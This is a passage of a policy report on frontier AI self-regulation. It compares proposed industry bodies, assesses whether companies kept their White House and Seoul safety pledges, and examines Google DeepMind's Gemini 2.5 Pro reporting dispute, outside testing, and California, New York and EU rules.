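| Who is on the board? | Six company representatives | Independent directors and industry representatives | A mix that includes independent experts and open-source representatives |
| Must companies follow its rules? | No, it gives advice | Yes, on the model of bodies such as FINRA | Not at first, but later they would have to pass its tests to deploy in the US |
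| Who checks models? | The companies, with any outsiders they invite | The companies at first, with outside auditors checking their procedures and later their models | The body, working with federal agencies and national laboratories on security risks |
| Who supervises it? | No government agency | A federal agency, such as the Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department | The federal government |

Google expects the FARO to draw on the Forum's guidelines when it writes rules, so the Forum could keep providing technical advice, but companies could no longer ignore that advice once it became a rule. A law would also let the FARO cover developers that would rather stay out, and a government agency could overrule it if it became too friendly with its members. Google also wants the FARO's staff to have security clearances, which would help them judge threats that governments keep secret.

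Supervision doesn't guarantee a tough regulator, though. Kahn described several complaints about FINRA. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted", but it labeled none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises firms in securities lawsuits, found at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. A body that depended on a handful of very rich AI companies for funding could easily be too lenient in the same way.

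### A new body without supervision

Hassabis's idea quickly won support from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and cautious praise from Altman and Elon Musk. Within three days the White House was reviewing a similar plan, according to a Bloomberg report described in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy. Under that plan, the SEC would have supervised the new body, as it supervises FINRA.

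OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body that grew out of Hassabis's proposal, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the three planned to launch it by early 2027 with no government oversight. According to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026), the companies had originally wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration.

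The planned authority would be more ambitious than the Forum. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. But nobody has explained how it would enforce its standards, and without supervision it might have little protection from antitrust lawsuits. If members could leave when they disliked a ruling, the authority would have much the same weakness as the Forum.

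The government has since moved part of the way back. On 29 September President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the message to companies as "police yourselves". In October, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reported that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, may permit the industry to set up a self-regulatory organization for safety and security standards. Permission alone would not let such an organization force a company to join or to hold back a dangerous model.

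## Whether companies kept their pledges

Nobody can enforce the White House and Seoul commitments, so they work only if companies choose to keep them. The record is mixed. Most leading companies have published safety frameworks and some test results, but it is much harder for outsiders to find out whether they guard their models well or would hold back a dangerous one. Even when a company has kept a promise, it might have done the same thing without making it.

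### The White House pledges

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the 15 companies that signed in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the eight pledges into 30 indicators, using the White House's wording. The pledge to protect model weights, for example, became three indicators covering secure storage, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. A company got a point for each indicator its public documents showed it had met.

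Two researchers separately scored each company on every indicator, using evidence the companies had released by the end of 2024. They agreed on about 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. Many disagreements came from vague wording in the pledges, such as "advancing privacy".

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Larter's present and former employers both beat the average comfortably, but each had gaps:

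| Pledge | Google | Microsoft | Average of all 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red teaming | 67% | 33% | 35% |
| Sharing information | 75% | 75% | 53% |
| Protecting model weights | 33% | 67% | 23% |
| Rewarding outsiders who find flaws | 50% | 100% | 34% |
| Marking AI-generated content | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Public reporting | 86% | 71% | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 100% | 75% | 55% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 67% | 67% | 35% |

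Microsoft did badly on red teaming because the researchers found no adequate evidence that it used outside testers or tested for every danger on the White House list. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for all of them.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 17% in their summary and 23% in their results, apparently because they counted Palantir as 0% in one and 100% in the other. Both figures are lower than the other seven averages.

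A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, but the company may still have acted. Only the pledge on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and a company with excellent security might keep the details secret because they would help a thief. Google scored zero for sharing information with governments, while OpenAI and Anthropic received the point for agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. Yet Isaac and Larter wrote in December 2025 that Google DeepMind had worked with the UK's institute since November 2023 to test the company's most capable models.

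Secrecy doesn't explain every low score. Companies averaged only 34% on rewarding outsiders who find flaws, and a reward scheme is useless if outsiders don't know about it. Some of the high scores are also too high. Companies that make no audio or image models automatically got a full score for marking such content, while the eight that do make them averaged 84%.

The study can't show how much the pledges changed what companies did. Members of the Frontier Model Forum scored 74% on average, against 41% for the other companies, but they are also the big developers whose work best fits the pledges. The companies that signed in July 2023 did better than those that signed in September, and Wang and colleagues suspect that this is because the early signatories' business practices matched the pledges more closely. All 16 companies published their models' capabilities, which they had a commercial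 reason to do anyway. To measure the effect of signing, researchers would need to know what each company did before it signed, or compare it with similar companies that never signed.

### The Seoul frameworks

The Seoul signatories had until February 2025 to publish a safety framework. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 had done so, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. METR's tracker, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists six signatories with no framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarized its existing rules, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

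The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses more recent evidence, up to 3 June 2026, but grades only seven of the signatories. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published frameworks, while Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had not.

These dates are some evidence that a promise can change what companies do even without a penalty. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the Seoul summit, so the pledge can't explain theirs. The other nine companies that published frameworks did so after the summit. Some may have been preparing for new laws, but the public deadline probably helped. Eight companies missed the deadline and faced little more than criticism.

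Many of the published frameworks are weak. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, judged all 12 against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The criteria are demanding for such a young field. But a company that adopted the best existing practice on each criterion would score 54%, so most could improve a lot without inventing anything.

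The vagueness matters most for accountability, because outsiders often can't tell what would count as breaking a vaguely worded framework. Companies often use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for big decisions like pausing development. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept.

The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model became too dangerous. Some now take into account what their competitors do, although the Seoul text makes no exception for rivals. A company can argue that pausing alone achieves little if a less careful rival goes ahead, but it would still be breaking its word if it released a model it considered intolerably dangerous because a competitor had done the same.

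The institute is not a neutral judge, which is a reason to treat its grades with caution. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic risks and that several of its seven reviewers share its concerns. Robert Trager, Larter's co-author on the certification plan, is also on the panel. But anyone can check the changes to the pause pledges by comparing versions of the frameworks.

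### What Microsoft and Google DeepMind wrote

The frameworks at least name particular risks, which the Seoul text does not. Microsoft's February 2025 framework covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, and models that can act on their own, including by doing AI research. Microsoft rates a model's abilities in each area as low, medium, high or critical.

In the passages that METR quotes, Microsoft rates a model as high if it gives "a meaningful uplift" to a person with a science education who wants to make and use a known weapon, and as critical if it significantly lowers the barriers for someone with little skill. The hypothetical model that can guide someone with modest training in biology through making a dangerous pathogen would probably get one of these ratings. Microsoft has set conditions for halting both development and deployment, but its staff would still have to decide what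 "meaningful" means and whether the safeguards were good enough.

Google DeepMind published its first framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul announcement, and has revised it three times. The current version, from April, is Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). A researcher at GovAI, an AI policy research group, reviewed it in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* and found it better than its predecessor. Google has added lower thresholds for abilities that could cause "significant" harm, alongside the existing ones for "severe" harm. It has also raised its security standard for models that people could misuse, with measures such as background checks and dedicated insider-threat teams. Wang and colleagues had found no public evidence of an insider-threat programme at Google at the end of 2024.

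The reviewer also found serious gaps. Google doesn't explain how significant harm from a biological weapon differs from severe harm, so two careful teams could put the made-up model in different categories. Google says it has assigned responsibilities and procedures for passing concerns upwards, but it doesn't say who can block a release or what happens when teams disagree.

The framework may also have become less strict about when to halt development. METR's December 2025 comparison, which used the previous version, listed Google DeepMind among the companies with conditions for halting development. By July 2026, one of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought the company had effectively voided its earlier pause commitments. Google's promise in Seoul to hold back an intolerably dangerous model still stands, regardless of what its framework now contains.

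### The Gemini 2.5 Pro dispute

The best-known accusation that a company broke its Seoul commitments concerns Google DeepMind. On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental, which anyone could use for free, without publishing anything about safety tests. The activist group PauseAI set out what happened next in PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*:

- On 3 April Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that the model had no model card, the document in which a company describes a model and its tests, because Google considered the release "experimental".
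- On 9 April a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model internally before release, but did not answer questions about whether the UK AI Security Institute had tested it.
- On 16 April, 22 days after the first release, Google made a nearly identical "preview" version available and published a model card that didn't mention outside testers.
- On 28 April Google added a mention of outside testers, but did not name them.

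Nolan (2025) writes in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that Google published a longer report in late June. In August, 60 UK lawmakers signed an open letter, published by PauseAI, accusing the company of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They complained that the report was late, that the first model card was minimal, and that Google would not confirm whether government agencies had taken part in the testing.

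An unnamed Google DeepMind spokesperson replied that the company was keeping its public commitments, including the Seoul ones. The spokesperson said that its models go through rigorous checks, including by the UK institute and other outside testers, and that "Gemini 2.5 is no exception". This reply is evidence of the company's position but not of Larter's, and it is unclear whether he had joined Google DeepMind by then.

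Much of the dispute is about what counts as "deployment". If an experimental release doesn't count, Google deployed the model on 16 April at the earliest and published a model card the same day. The lawmakers wanted Google to define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model, which would make the date 25 March. Their definition is better, because someone who wanted to misuse the model could do so from the first day, even if Google called the release experimental.

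Even this definition doesn't prove that Google broke its promise to assess the model before deploying it. The company said it had done internal tests, and publishing the results late is different from skipping the tests. PauseAI itself accused Google only of violating "the spirit" of that commitment. The pledges also required public reporting but set no deadline for it. A strict reader could therefore say that Google eventually complied, though people had used the model for three weeks without the information.

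The complaint about outside testers is stronger. Google had promised to explain how outsiders, including governments, take part in its risk assessments, if they do. It didn't answer a direct question about this in April. Its August reply was the first to name the UK institute, but still didn't describe what the institute had tested. Google seems to have broken its promise at least between April and August.

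Google could hardly have claimed that its pledges did not cover the model, because it had advertised the model as beating competitors by "meaningful margins". OpenAI did make that argument about GPT-4.1 in 2025, when it published no safety report on the grounds that the model was "not a frontier model".

### What outside testers add

In December 2025, three and a half months after Nolan reported on the letter, Isaac and Larter gave some of the information the lawmakers had asked for. They named the UK AI Security Institute and three private organizations, Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode, as testers of Google DeepMind's models. They didn't say which dangers each had tested for, or when.

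Under their research agreement, Google DeepMind will share models, data and ideas with the UK AI Security Institute, and the two will publish joint work. The topics include how to monitor a model's chain of thought (the written reasoning it produces before an answer) for signs of trouble, and how AI affects people's emotional wellbeing and the economy. In *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*, the institute describes the agreement as building on its existing work on testing models. Neither party's announcement mentions a duty to publish what the institute finds about a particular model.

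Outside testers can still find dangers that a company's own staff have missed, and a company can less easily exaggerate its testing when a government institute knows what was done. But a company that chooses its testers can also avoid those likely to cause it trouble. The Future of Life Institute noted that Google DeepMind and OpenAI offer to pay some testers, which limits their independence. Outside testing can also finish too late to prevent harm from a company's internal use of a model. OpenAI disclosed that its staff had been using one model widely for some time before outsiders finished testing it.

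Testing a model also doesn't show whether the company followed its own framework. An auditor would need to see internal records and decisions to check that, but almost no company allows a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. Anthropic has gone further than most by promising to seek outside review of its risk reports under certain conditions. Google has said only that it may involve outsiders "as needed".

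### Pledges that are now law

Some of the promises are now legal requirements in California. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. That is a small sum for companies that spend billions on computing, and Stelling and colleagues note that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation.

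The law also requires companies to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act sets a general limit of 72 hours. The White House pledge on sharing information had no deadline. In the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey, OpenAI said it had no written requirement to notify any outside body.

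In the EU, the AI Act puts legal duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose models. They can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework with measurable levels of risk, a stricter requirement than any in the Seoul text. They must also report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral have signed the code, xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta has declined. Mistral could therefore have given regulators an unpublished framework, which would satisfy the code but not its promise in Seoul to publish one.

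California's SB 53 makes a company follow its own framework but largely lets the company choose the thresholds in it. A company risks a fine if it promises to stop at a precise point and then carries on, but it risks very little if it only promises to "consider" stopping. The law may therefore give companies a reason to make the next version of their frameworks vaguer. The EU's code partly avoids this weakness.
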